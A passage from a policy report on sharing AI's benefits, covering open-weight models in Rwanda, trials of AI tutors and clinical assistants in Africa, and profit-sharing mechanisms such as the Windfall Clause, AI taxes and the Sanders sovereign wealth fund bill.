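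OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest here, since it sells what everyone would have a right to. Tech Policy Press also points out that OpenAI lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, an AI safety bill that included a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups. The most charitable explanation is that OpenAI objected to a state regulating frontier AI, not to the cluster.

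OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the proposals "early and exploratory", and the company is paying others to develop them. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes grants to 14 projects, announced in August 2026 and worth $1 million in total plus up to $1 million in API credits. The European Centre for International Political Economy will write a practical framework for the right. IMPA, a Brazilian mathematics institute, will study what researchers need besides access, such as engineering support and computing power, and what it costs. The results are due in 2027.

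### Open-weight models

When a model's weights are open, a country can run its own copy, which no supplier can switch off. The developers in Kigali can fine-tune the model on their own recordings, run it on machines in Rwanda so that patient records never leave the country, and pay no access fee.

Running the model still costs money. At the average price that companies bid in India's compute scheme, one chip costs about $11,000 a year, far more than the $324 a single clinic would pay for the API. A thousand clinics could share a dozen chips for about $130,000 a year, or $130 each, which is almost $200 less than the API. But the project would also have to pay people to keep the system running, and if staff and maintenance cost $200,000 a year, the saving disappears.

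API prices have fallen since January 2025, so a local system now compares even less favorably on cost. The argument for open weights in Rwanda therefore depends more on control and adaptation than on cost. A ministry can also get some control and adaptation by paying a hosting company to run an open model. If the host raises its prices, the ministry can move the same model to another host.

In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues judged the best open models to be relatively close in ability to the best closed ones. A clinic would hardly notice a small difference. But the largest open models need several linked chips just to load, so a project with a small budget would probably use a smaller and less capable one.

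Some of the open models that poorer countries use are Chinese. Microsoft found that DeepSeek's models have already spread in Africa, and a team in Kigali could build on them too. These models give the Rwandan government an alternative when it negotiates with American companies. They also create a milder form of dependence, because Rwanda can keep the weights it has but can't make anyone release the next version. Dennis and colleagues warn that developers may stop releasing good open models if rising training costs leave only a few competitors.

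### When a system counts as a digital public good

AI systems that are free to download may not benefit the people who need them most. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies open-source software, data, standards and content that have strong safeguards and advance the UN's development goals. The label is meant to help governments find tools they can reuse, but no AI system had earned it by July 2026, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a UN University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026).

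The existing standard suits ordinary software, where anyone who has the code can run and change the program. An AI system also includes weights and training data. If the standard required only the code, the label could go to a system that nobody else could rebuild. Requiring the weights and data as well might force a medical project to publish its patients' records, and some developers would have to release models that are easy to misuse.

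Stinckwich and colleagues therefore treat openness as a matter of degree. They recommend grading it with the Model Openness Framework, which looks at how many of a model's components the developer has released, and they want assessors to judge the model in its own right as well as the system around it. An open licence alone wouldn't be enough. Applicants would also need to provide:

- evidence that public bodies are ready to use the system;
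- a small set of compulsory measurements of its public value and risks;
- a map of who is responsible for what, with a way for people to get redress when something goes wrong.

Funders would renew their support only after regular reports on results, so a project couldn't keep its funding on the basis of its original certificate alone. Before adopting the system, countries would also need people who can test and audit it locally.

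The Kigali assistant could probably meet the openness requirement if the team published its code, its fine-tuned weights and a set of acted consultations. Proving that clinics can run the assistant would take longer. The proposals draw partly on a survey of only 37 people, and work on adapting the standard is still under way, so a funder shouldn't wait for the label when it can write the same conditions into a grant now.

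### How cheap access goes wrong

If a plan is cheaper in one country, people elsewhere may buy it there or resell it. Someone in Chicago can buy the Kenyan plan through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. Few people would bother to save $3 a month on Go, but many more would if the Kenyan price fell to 11 cents, and businesses might buy API access in bulk at the low rate and resell it. Selling through local phone networks, as Google did with Jio, makes this harder because the buyer needs a local phone account. For a clinic scheme, the health ministry can supply a list of staff.

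AI works less well in languages such as Kinyarwanda and usually costs more to use, so a buyer can get a worse product even at a discount. Software splits text into tokens based on what was common in the text used to design it, so a sentence in a rare language usually takes more tokens than its English translation. If a Kinyarwanda sentence takes twice as many, a clinic that pays per token through the API pays twice as much for the same conversation, and a 50% discount only brings the cost down to the full English price. A buyer should therefore compare the cost of complete consultations in the local language and test the answers on recordings that the company has never seen.

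Subsidies often go to people who would have used AI anyway. In July 2025, before Go reached Kenya, a survey report cited by HapaKenya put ChatGPT use at 42.1% of the country's internet users, the highest share in the world. Suppose a donor bought Go for 100,000 randomly chosen Kenyan internet users, at a cost of $6 million a year. About 42,000 of them would already be using ChatGPT. If all the others took it up, the donor would pay just over $100 for each new user. If only a fifth of them did, the donor would pay more than $500. The cost per new user could be even higher, because existing users are the most likely to accept the offer.

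Existing users get something, but how much depends on what they would have done without the subsidy. If a teacher was going to buy Go anyway, the donor's $60 saves her $60 and OpenAI earns nothing extra. If she would have stayed on the free tier, OpenAI receives $60 for a customer it used to serve for free, and she gets higher limits that she may never reach. OpenAI may also have been planning to cut the price to win customers, and it has less reason to do so once a donor is paying. Dennis and colleagues suspect that AI companies already sell below cost to build their user base.

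A donor can reduce this waste by inviting several companies to compete for the contract and by paying for uses that the market neglects. For example, paying for AI support for a nurse's consultations in Kinyarwanda is less likely to replace private spending than paying for a general chatbot in Nairobi.

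## Testing whether access leaves recipients better off

A subsidy can give a nurse access to an AI assistant she would never have paid for, yet not help her patients. A funder can tell from log-in records that she opened the assistant, but not whether its advice changed a prescription or whether the change was right. To find out, the funder needs a comparison group, an outcome that matters to the recipients, and separate results for different kinds of recipient.

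### What usage figures miss

Pilots often report how much people like a service, because that is easy to ask about. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI farm-advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A study of 800 farmers found a net promoter score of about 60, meaning the share of enthusiastic users was about 60 percentage points larger than the share of dissatisfied ones. That is a high score, but it doesn't show whether the farmers harvested more.

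Usage figures are better at ruling out a gain than at proving one, because people don't benefit from an app they never open. Voluntary take-up of new tools is often only about 5%, according to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Comparing users with non-users doesn't prove a gain either, since farmers who try a new app first might have had better harvests anyway. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which farmers get the app. The two groups should then be alike on average, so any later difference too large to be luck must come from the app or anything provided with it.

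Choosing which outcome to measure is harder when AI can do the task itself. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without. The AI group wrote better essays, which is weak evidence that they learned more. But they also scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test without AI straight afterwards, and 0.21 higher on another a week later. (A gain of 0.25 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.) The students who had AI write for them, probably fewer than ten, lost their advantage when they wrote a second essay without it.

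It makes sense to test pupils without AI, because they will have to sit exams on their own. A nurse will still have her AI assistant next year, so its benefit should be judged by how her patients fare while she uses it.

### AI tutors in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

In June and July 2024, pupils at nine state schools in Benin City, Nigeria, stayed after class to practise English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues evaluated the programme for the World Bank in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025). They held a lottery among 1,328 volunteers, most of them about 15 years old, and offered the 657 winners twelve 90-minute sessions. Pupils worked in pairs at a computer while a teacher gave them opening prompts and kept them on task. The other 671 volunteers continued their normal lessons.

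After six weeks, the winners were 0.24 standard deviations ahead in English on a written test (95% confidence interval roughly 0.10 to 0.37). They were also 0.21 standard deviations ahead on the schools' own exam, which covered much more than the sessions had.

However, only about 64% of the winners and 50% of the others took the final test. If the missing winners were mostly those who had learned little, the result overstates the programme's benefit. De Simone and colleagues still found an English gain of 0.20 under pessimistic assumptions about the missing pupils. The result also depends heavily on one large school. Without it, the gain on the whole test, which included questions about AI and computers, falls from 0.31 to 0.16.

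Even if the gain is real, it doesn't measure the effect of Copilot alone. The winners got up to 18 hours of extra English, a teacher's attention, a computer and an internet connection, and the other pupils got none of these. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time with teachers explains much, because human tutoring tends to have little effect outside very small groups, and these sessions had about 30 pupils. That's a reasonable argument, but a third group given 18 hours of ordinary teaching would have provided better evidence.

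A trial that enrolled 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone in late 2025 removed some of this doubt. Google and Fab AI, an educational technology organisation, randomly chose half of 48 maths classes in 12 schools to use Google's chatbot, Gemini, in two of their four weekly lessons. The other classes had the same number of lessons, and all the teachers received the same one-day training before anyone knew which classes would get Gemini. After eight weeks, the Gemini classes were 0.26 standard deviations ahead, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

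That gain might be due to the tablets and computers, the work in pairs, or the careful planning that each Gemini lesson required, but not to extra lessons or teacher training. Google was also testing its own product, although an outside firm set the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

Both trials measured learning, which is much better evidence than log-ins, but neither followed the pupils long enough to show whether they retained it. AI can also hold pupils back if they rely on it too heavily. De Simone and colleagues cite a maths trial in Turkey that found this, and in which prompts designed to protect learning gave better results.

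### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

The closest evidence for Horizon 1000 comes from Penda Health, which runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its assistant, AI Consult, checks a clinician's notes during the visit and raises an alert if something looks wrong.

The first large study of the current version was Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). It covered nearly 40,000 visits, and the assistant reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. OpenAI, whose model the assistant uses, published the study jointly with Penda. Fewer errors may not mean healthier patients, because many people recover despite a wrong diagnosis, and a correct prescription doesn't help someone who can't afford the drugs.

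Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the assistant's effect on patients in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, they randomly gave the assistant to 52 of 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, at 16 Penda clinics. They enrolled 9,691 patients and checked for treatment failure within 14 days. Both groups of clinicians used the same computerised records, so this trial separates the AI's effect from that of the equipment and staff around it better than the school trials do.

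Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the assistant and 2.0% of patients whose clinician did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the assistant may have made no difference. The adjustment probably reverses the raw comparison because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. In Kawangware, for example, 329 patients saw a clinician with the assistant and 24 saw one without it.

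The clinicians' notes clearly improved with the assistant, and the odds that experts would find a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 70% higher. A funder who had measured only the notes would have reported a success and missed that patients in both groups were equally satisfied.

The trial may have been too small to detect a benefit. Its central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 22,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Clinicians also often disregarded the advice. Experts who reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them, but clinicians followed it fully in only a fifth of cases. A better model may not help much unless clinicians follow its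 advice more often.

Two weeks is also too short to measure some benefits. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold until an alert prompted the clinician to check his heart. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, the clinician would have sent him home, and he might well have counted as a success at a 14-day follow-up.

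Penda already audits its care closely, so the same assistant could improve care more in a clinic with lower standards, or less if that clinic has no computerised records for it to check or no drugs to prescribe.

### Small businesses and farms

In an earlier Kenyan trial in 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave about half of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser built on GPT-4. Their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were already doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while more successful owners may have gained over 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it.

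Revenue and profit are the right outcomes to measure for a shopkeeper. The adviser was just a WhatsApp contact, so the trial comes fairly close to testing the model alone. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models probably give better advice, but owners still have to choose which advice to follow.

Two trials of newer tools are under way but have not published results. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson et al., 2026) describes a trial that gives entrepreneurs in Kampala an AI mentor designed to help them understand their customers. IPA, a research organisation, is helping to run a pilot in Tanzania with 1,200 small-business owners. They get training and a voice-based AI adviser, which should suit people who read with difficulty.

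Good trials are planned in farming, but there are few answers so far. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* is the registered plan for a trial of an advice app, Farmer.Chat, in 600 Kenyan villages. The researchers will measure yields and household income as well as what farmers know. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate et al., 2026) describes a planned comparison of three groups of villages. One gets nothing new, one gets farm advisers trained to use the app, and one gets trained advisers who also introduce farmers to it. The comparison should show whether farmers need the app themselves or whether it is enough for their adviser to have it.

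A Kenyan project combines AI advice with tools that coordinate farmers and local agents. The full trial will add a group that gets only the advice, so the researchers can tell which part works, according to J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*.

### Who gains most

Stronger pupils gained more in both school trials. In Sierra Leone, pupils gained 0.20 more for each standard deviation of prior skill in maths. If the average pupil gained 0.26, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06, and a pupil one standard deviation above gained about 0.45. In Nigeria, pupils from better-off homes also gained more, perhaps because many poorer pupils had hardly used a computer before.

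The weaker pupils in Nigeria still learned more than they would have without the programme, whereas the weaker businesses in Kenya lost money. A wider gap might be acceptable if everyone is better off, but a scheme that harms the people it was meant to help shouldn't be called benefit sharing.

AI doesn't always favour more able users. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which adults with less education kept some of their AI-assisted improvement on a later task without AI. *Verified, not generated* (2026) suggests that results may be mixed because they depend on who has to judge the AI's output. People who already know the subject should gain most when users must judge it themselves, but weaker students should benefit too if a tutor checks the material first.

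That explanation fits the Kenyan businesses well. In Sierra Leone, the stronger pupils gained more even though teachers planned and supervised the lessons. However, nobody checked Gemini's replies before the pupils saw them. Google suspects that low motivation and weak reading and digital skills held the weaker pupils back. A funder could test these ideas by giving some struggling users a voice interface, and others a short list of suggestions that a local expert has approved.

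### What a gain costs

The programme in the Nigerian trial cost $31,669 for 657 pupils, or about $48 each. Dividing that by the gain in English scores, 0.238 standard deviations, gives about $200 per standard deviation. Both the cost and the gain include every pupil who won a place, even those who skipped sessions.

| Assumption | Cost per pupil | English gain | Cost per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
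| Main estimate | $48 | 0.238 | $200 |
| Low end of the confidence interval | $48 | 0.105 | $460 |
| High end of the confidence interval | $48 | 0.371 | $130 |
| Adjusted for the kinds of pupil who missed the test | $48 | 0.194 | $250 |
| Repeat of the programme, variable costs only | $27 | 0.238 | $110 |

De Simone and colleagues give a marginal cost of $9 a pupil in their text, but the variable costs they itemise add up to $27, which is the safer figure for a budget. Neither figure includes electricity or school buildings, and the total includes only six weeks' wear on the computers. A school that had to buy computers would pay far more at the start.

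De Simone and colleagues equate the English gain with a year and a half of normal schooling in Nigeria. They estimate that it will raise each pupil's wages by 14% over a 40-year career, which would make the programme's benefits 161 to 260 times its cost. That is a lot to infer from six weeks of lessons, especially since the wage estimate uses Kenyan data and nobody knows whether these pupils will still have the advantage next year. It seems safer to compare the $200 with what the same gain would cost through ordinary after-school teaching.

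The model behind Penda's assistant cost four cents a patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients. On the central estimate, the assistant avoids five failures per 1,000 patients, at a cost of $8 each. At the optimistic end of the range, the cost is about $3 per failure avoided, while at the pessimistic end the assistant causes one extra failure. Patients whose clinician had the assistant also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, which is more than the model cost. The four-cent figure excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software, which might matter more to a small clinic network than the cost of the model.

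### Why results may shrink at national scale

Pilots usually take place where the programme has a good chance of working. The Nigerian schools all had computer labs, and the pupils were volunteers, about half of those eligible. Each school in Sierra Leone had a monitor who charged the devices and helped with technical problems. With that support, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes completed the full 12 hours. A ministry that copies the programme in thousands of schools may drop the monitors to save money, and many of the devices may then go unused.

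Luck is another reason later trials often show smaller effects. Funders tend to expand the pilots with the best results, and some of those results were partly due to chance. De Simone and colleagues acknowledge that effects in education typically shrink as trials get larger.

The comparison group changes too. As more pupils start using AI on their own, a national programme adds less to what they would have done anyway. Businesses can also gain at each other's expense. If an AI adviser helps one vegetable stall win customers from another, giving it to every stall may leave total sales unchanged.

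The cost per person can fall enough to make up for a smaller effect. A phone service that sends advice to farmers in Odisha, India, cost $0.70 per farmer a year when it reached 1.4 million people. It now reaches nearly 7 million at $0.15 each, according to Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*. At that price, the service could lose three quarters of its effect per farmer and still be slightly better value than before. Tutoring is unlikely to get cheaper as fast, because each new group of pupils needs a teacher and computers.

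### What to measure before expanding

Organisers can test a large programme as it grows. Horizon 1000 can't reach all its clinics at once, so its organisers could draw lots to decide which get the tools first and compare them with those still waiting. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, randomised the rollout of the Odisha service in this way among 13,675 rice farmers. Following 100 patients at each of the 1,000 clinics would give a sample of 100,000. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths would take a larger sample, so each clinic should probably follow several hundred patients.

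Some clinics should get the computers, connection and training without the AI assistant. If they improve as much as the clinics that get the assistant too, the programme can leave it out. Another group could receive the value of the whole package in cash, as in some trials of other aid programmes.

For a clinic programme, the funder should collect:

- treatment failures, hospital admissions and deaths, with errors and notes as clues to why these change;
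- separate results for rural clinics, less experienced clinicians and patients who speak only Kinyarwanda;
- the full cost, including devices, repairs, technical support and staff time;
- how often clinicians follow the advice once the outside support team has left, and how well they work when the system is down.

The last item matters because clinicians may lose skills they no longer practise, a risk that Agweyu and colleagues raise. The funder should also keep a small comparison group after the main trial, since the AI company will keep changing the model. Google replaced the version of Gemini used in the Sierra Leone trial before the trial finished.

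The funder should decide before the results arrive which findings would stop the expansion. That decision can reasonably depend on the price. If an assistant costs four cents a patient and has caused no known harm, it makes sense to continue the expansion while collecting more data, even if the benefit is uncertain. For a tutoring programme that costs $48 a pupil, the same uncertainty would be a good reason to run another trial before expanding.

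## Capturing a share of the profits

An AI clinic assistant still needs funding every year after it passes its trial, and Horizon 1000 depends on gifts that its donors can stop. A claim on AI profits might last longer, and it would grow if AI became as lucrative as investors hope. A company can pledge part of its future profits, a government can tax them, or the public can own shares in the company.

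Different ways of capturing AI profits produce money at very different times. Suppose an AI company makes $10 billion a year before tax, pays no dividends and is worth $200 billion. The Windfall Clause, the best-known promise to share profits, would yield nothing, because $10 billion is far below its threshold. The American federal profits tax, at 21%, could yield up to $2.1 billion this year. A 5% shareholding would yield no cash, though its owner could sell it for about $10 billion.

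### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause as a contract in which a firm agrees to donate a share of its annual profits. The share rises as the firm's profits grow relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band.

If gross world product is roughly $120 trillion, a firm with pre-tax profits of 2% of that, or $2.4 trillion, would owe the following under the illustrative rates.

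| Profit as a share of gross world product | In dollars | Rate | Owed by the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $240 billion |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% | $0 |
| **Total** | | | **$250.8 billion** |

That is about 10% of the firm's profit, or $30 for each person on Earth. A firm that earned exactly 1% of gross world product would owe less than 1% of its profit, roughly what a typical large American company already gives to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues included these small early payments because a firm that has been paying for years can't easily argue that it never meant to be bound, and because the body that receives the money gets some practice while the sums are small.

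In 2018 Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of gross world product, and only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to owe anything. Apple has since reached the lowest band in which companies owe money. It reported about $133 billion before tax for its 2025 financial year, so it would have owed 1% of the $13 billion above the threshold, or $130 million. AI developers are still far below the threshold. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. Cash flow isn't profit, but at that rate Anthropic would have to earn about 15 times as much before it owed anything, and about 150 times as much to reach the 20% band.

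The clause also raises far more from one giant firm than from several large ones. A single firm with profits of 5% of gross world product would owe about $970 billion a year. Ten firms with profits of 0.5% each would owe $48 billion between them, even though their total profit would be the same. This is partly deliberate, because O'Keefe and colleagues were worried about extreme concentration, but it means the clause could raise little from an AI boom that makes a dozen companies very rich.

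### Making the promise stick

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the firm sign the contract with a distributor, the organisation that will receive the money and pass it on, so that someone can take the firm to court if it breaks the contract. Two parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, so the distributor must be independent of the firm. It should also be set up before there is any money to distribute. After the Second World War, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that had made large profits from uranium offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

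Moving profits abroad would do little to help a firm avoid the clause. To cut its taxes, a multinational can let a subsidiary in a low-tax country own its software and charge the rest of the group for using it. But the clause would apply to consolidated profits, meaning the whole group's earnings wherever it books them. It could also cover affiliates that hadn't signed.

Other ways of avoiding payment are harder to prevent. A firm can spend its profits on data centres it doesn't need, or hand parts of its business to its own shareholders as separate companies. The firm that owed $970 billion would save more than $900 billion a year by splitting into ten companies, so the contract should bind all companies that take over the firm's models and base the payment on their combined profits.

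The parties also need to agree on what profit means. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion because its rising value forced it to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares. A contract based on reported profit would have excused Anthropic from paying because it had become more valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on a company's stock market value instead. Directors can't easily lower that value without upsetting shareholders, but the company might owe money it hasn't earned.

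Shareholders may object to any of this, since directors have a duty to act in the company's interests. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows reasonable gifts, and its courts have used the tax deduction limit of 10% of taxable income as a guide to what is reasonable. A payment under the clause could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm signs. They compare the promise to the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and later brought him over $5 billion.

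In their example, a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounting by 10% a year, the expected cost today is

0.01 × $488 billion × 0.9^41 ÷ 0.1 ≈ $650 million

which is somewhat more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The trouble is that this argument gets weaker as AI companies get closer to a windfall. For a firm with a 20% chance of owing the same amount from ten years' time, the formula gives $340 billion, and no director could pass that off as ordinary corporate giving. A public benefit corporation has more room. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, explains that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

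### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was the closest thing to a working windfall clause. Returns above the cap were reserved for its non-profit, and the cap for the first outside investors was 100 times their investment.

OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Later share sales have probably reduced its percentage.

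Whether the foundation got a good deal depends on how profitable AI becomes. Suppose the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion (an invented figure) and the foundation had no other claim. If the company ended up worth $500 billion, the foundation would get nothing under the cap but $130 billion from a 26% stake. The two arrangements would give it the same amount if the company were worth about $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, it would get $4 trillion under the cap and only $1.3 trillion from the stake, leaving aside any extra shares. The foundation gave up most of its claim on an extreme windfall for a much better claim on ordinary success. That may have been sensible for a charity, but the cap existed to share an extreme windfall.

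The cap was easy to change because the non-profit that stood to gain from it also controlled the company, which needed money from investors who disliked the cap. The main outside pressure came from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and could have challenged the restructuring in court. A company that has never been a charity wouldn't face that pressure.

A board set up inside a company to protect its mission can also lose to a determined owner. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, an independent board was supposed to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever removed the brand's chief executive during a political dispute and eventually spun off its ice cream businesses (Fortune, 2026).

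### Taxing AI

A government can tax a company that has made no promise to share its profits. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveys proposed taxes on consumption, capital, compute, tokens and AI services, which differ considerably in when they raise money and what they discourage.

An ordinary profits tax raises little from a company that can deduct the cost of new chips as fast as it buys them. It can also prevent useful investment. Suppose investors will build a data centre only if it earns them at least 8% a year after tax, and it would earn 10% before tax. A 25% tax on the whole return leaves them 7.5%, so they don't build it. A 25% tax on only the part above 8% leaves them 9.5%, so they do. Economists call the return above that minimum a rent. It is the safest part of AI profits to tax, but a tax office can't easily tell how much of a company's profit is rent.

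Capital gains tax usually applies when shareholders sell. An AI founder can hold shares for decades and borrow against them while their value multiplies, so the revenue may arrive long after the workers who need it have lost their jobs. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests a higher capital gains rate, or taxes on the relevant companies, to pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

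A charge on AI use, say per million tokens, would raise money at once, even from companies that make losses. But it would apply equally to a nurse's question and to a chatbot that replaces a call centre, and companies would probably pass much of it on to customers. An American token tax could therefore raise a Rwandan clinic's bills and send the proceeds to the US government. Firms could avoid a charge on API use by running open-weight models on their own machines. A tax on compute would cover those machines, but it would also give companies a reason to build their data centres abroad.

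An automation tax directly targets the loss of wages, but it is hard to decide which machines have replaced someone. If a bank dismisses 1,000 clerks and installs software, the answer seems clear, but a new bank that never hires any clerks may take the first bank's customers and owe nothing. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites scholars who doubt that anyone can define, administer or justify such taxes well. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds a case for taxing AI once people in cognitive jobs have begun to consider switching to manual ones, and suggests that this could happen soon. Presumably the tax helps at that point by holding up pay in the cognitive jobs, so that fewer people leave them.

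*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reports work by the economists Korinek and Lockwood on the transition period, when automation is reducing workers' share of income but hasn't yet replaced most workers. Taxes on wages would then bring in less and less, and consumption taxes could fund much of the redistribution instead. A constant tax on spending doesn't discourage investment, because it takes the same fraction whether people spend their money now or invest it and spend the proceeds later.

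By itself, a consumption tax takes a larger share of income from the poor, who spend nearly everything they earn, so it has to come with payments to households. At a rate of 10%, a household that spends $20,000 a year pays $2,000, and one that spends $200,000 pays $20,000. If the government divides the $22,000 equally between them, the poorer household ends up $9,000 better off.

Korinek and Lockwood think consumption taxes may fail once AI can do nearly all work. If most of the economy's output goes into more chips and power stations, households buy only a small part of it, and a tax on their purchases misses the rest. The government would then need either to tax capital, despite the damage to investment, or to already own some capital.

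### Three plans for sharing ownership

A government that taxes a company's profits at 21% already gains and loses with the company, much like someone who owns 21% of the shares. But it can't vote or sell its claim, and it gets nothing while the company's value is based on profits investors expect in the future. Three plans published in 2026 would share ownership itself.

In April, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. The proposal doesn't commit the company to contributing a specific number of shares. In June, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would take half of every large AI company. In October, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit some of its shares to a fund.

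| | OpenAI's proposal | Sanders bill | Anthropic's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Not fixed | 50% of each company; $7 trillion by Sanders's estimate | 5% of Anthropic, perhaps more later |
| Who controls it | Not settled | Seven commissioners chosen by the president and Congress | Anthropic |
| Voluntary for companies? | Not settled | No | Yes |
| Who benefits | Every citizen | People in the United States | Whomever Anthropic chooses |
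| Status | An idea for discussion | Introduced; unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress | A pledge that needed shareholder approval |

The Sanders bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robots or models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. The company would pay no cash, but each old share would represent half as much of the company as before. A firm with other businesses, such as Google, would first have to separate its AI operations from the rest, and the bill allows only 90 days for that. Moving abroad wouldn't usually exempt a company whose shareholders or managers stayed much the same.

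### Where the $1,000 would come from

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend from the fund could pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. The multiplication is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which Columbia Gorge News calculates is about $1,045 a person.

The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, but only if this doesn't require selling shares. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends and conceded that many AI firms aren't profitable. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total to give the fund its $350 billion. Large American technology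 companies usually pay annual dividends of less than 1% of their value, and some pay none.

| Dividends as a share of company value | Fund's income | Per person | Gap to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $350 billion | $1,045 | None |
| 1% | $70 billion | $209 | $280 billion |
| 0.5% | $35 billion | $104 | $315 billion |
| None | $0 | $0 | $350 billion |

Congress could borrow the difference, but the payment would then be ordinary deficit spending, even if an AI fund paid it out. The fund could also use its shareholder votes to demand bigger dividends, which would leave the companies with less to invest. Congress would still have to approve the spending, and could put the money into housing or health care instead of cheques. A safer promise would be a fixed share of the dividends the fund receives, even if that came to $20 a person in the first year.

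### The effect on new investment

Sanders's office describes the levy as a one-time tax, but the bill also requires a company that later issues more shares, including shares for its employees, to give the fund an equal number.

Suppose a company that has already paid the tax sells shares to raise $100 million for a project that will be worth $120 million. The new investors need shares worth the $100 million they put in. The fund still owns half of the company, so it gains half of the $120 million, or $60 million. Together they receive $160 million from a project worth $120 million, so the remaining private owners lose $40 million even though the project is worth more than it cost. Those owners would break even only if the project were worth $200 million.

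Projects paid for with past profits or loans don't have this problem, so the burden would fall mainly on young companies that need to sell shares to grow. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November, which it plans to use partly for compute. Raising that money would have been far harder if Anthropic had been required to give the Treasury a free share for every new one it issued. Exempting shares that a company sells for cash at the market price would largely fix this, but it would also let the public's half shrink over time.

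The threshold could also discourage start-ups from growing. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a new company would owe the tax once its AI sales reached $200 million, so a start-up with sales of $199 million would have a strong reason to stay below the threshold. The Windfall Clause avoids this problem because a firm that earns more always keeps more. A public fund could avoid it too by taking, say, 1% of a company at $200 million in sales and a little more at each later stage.

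### Anthropic's fund

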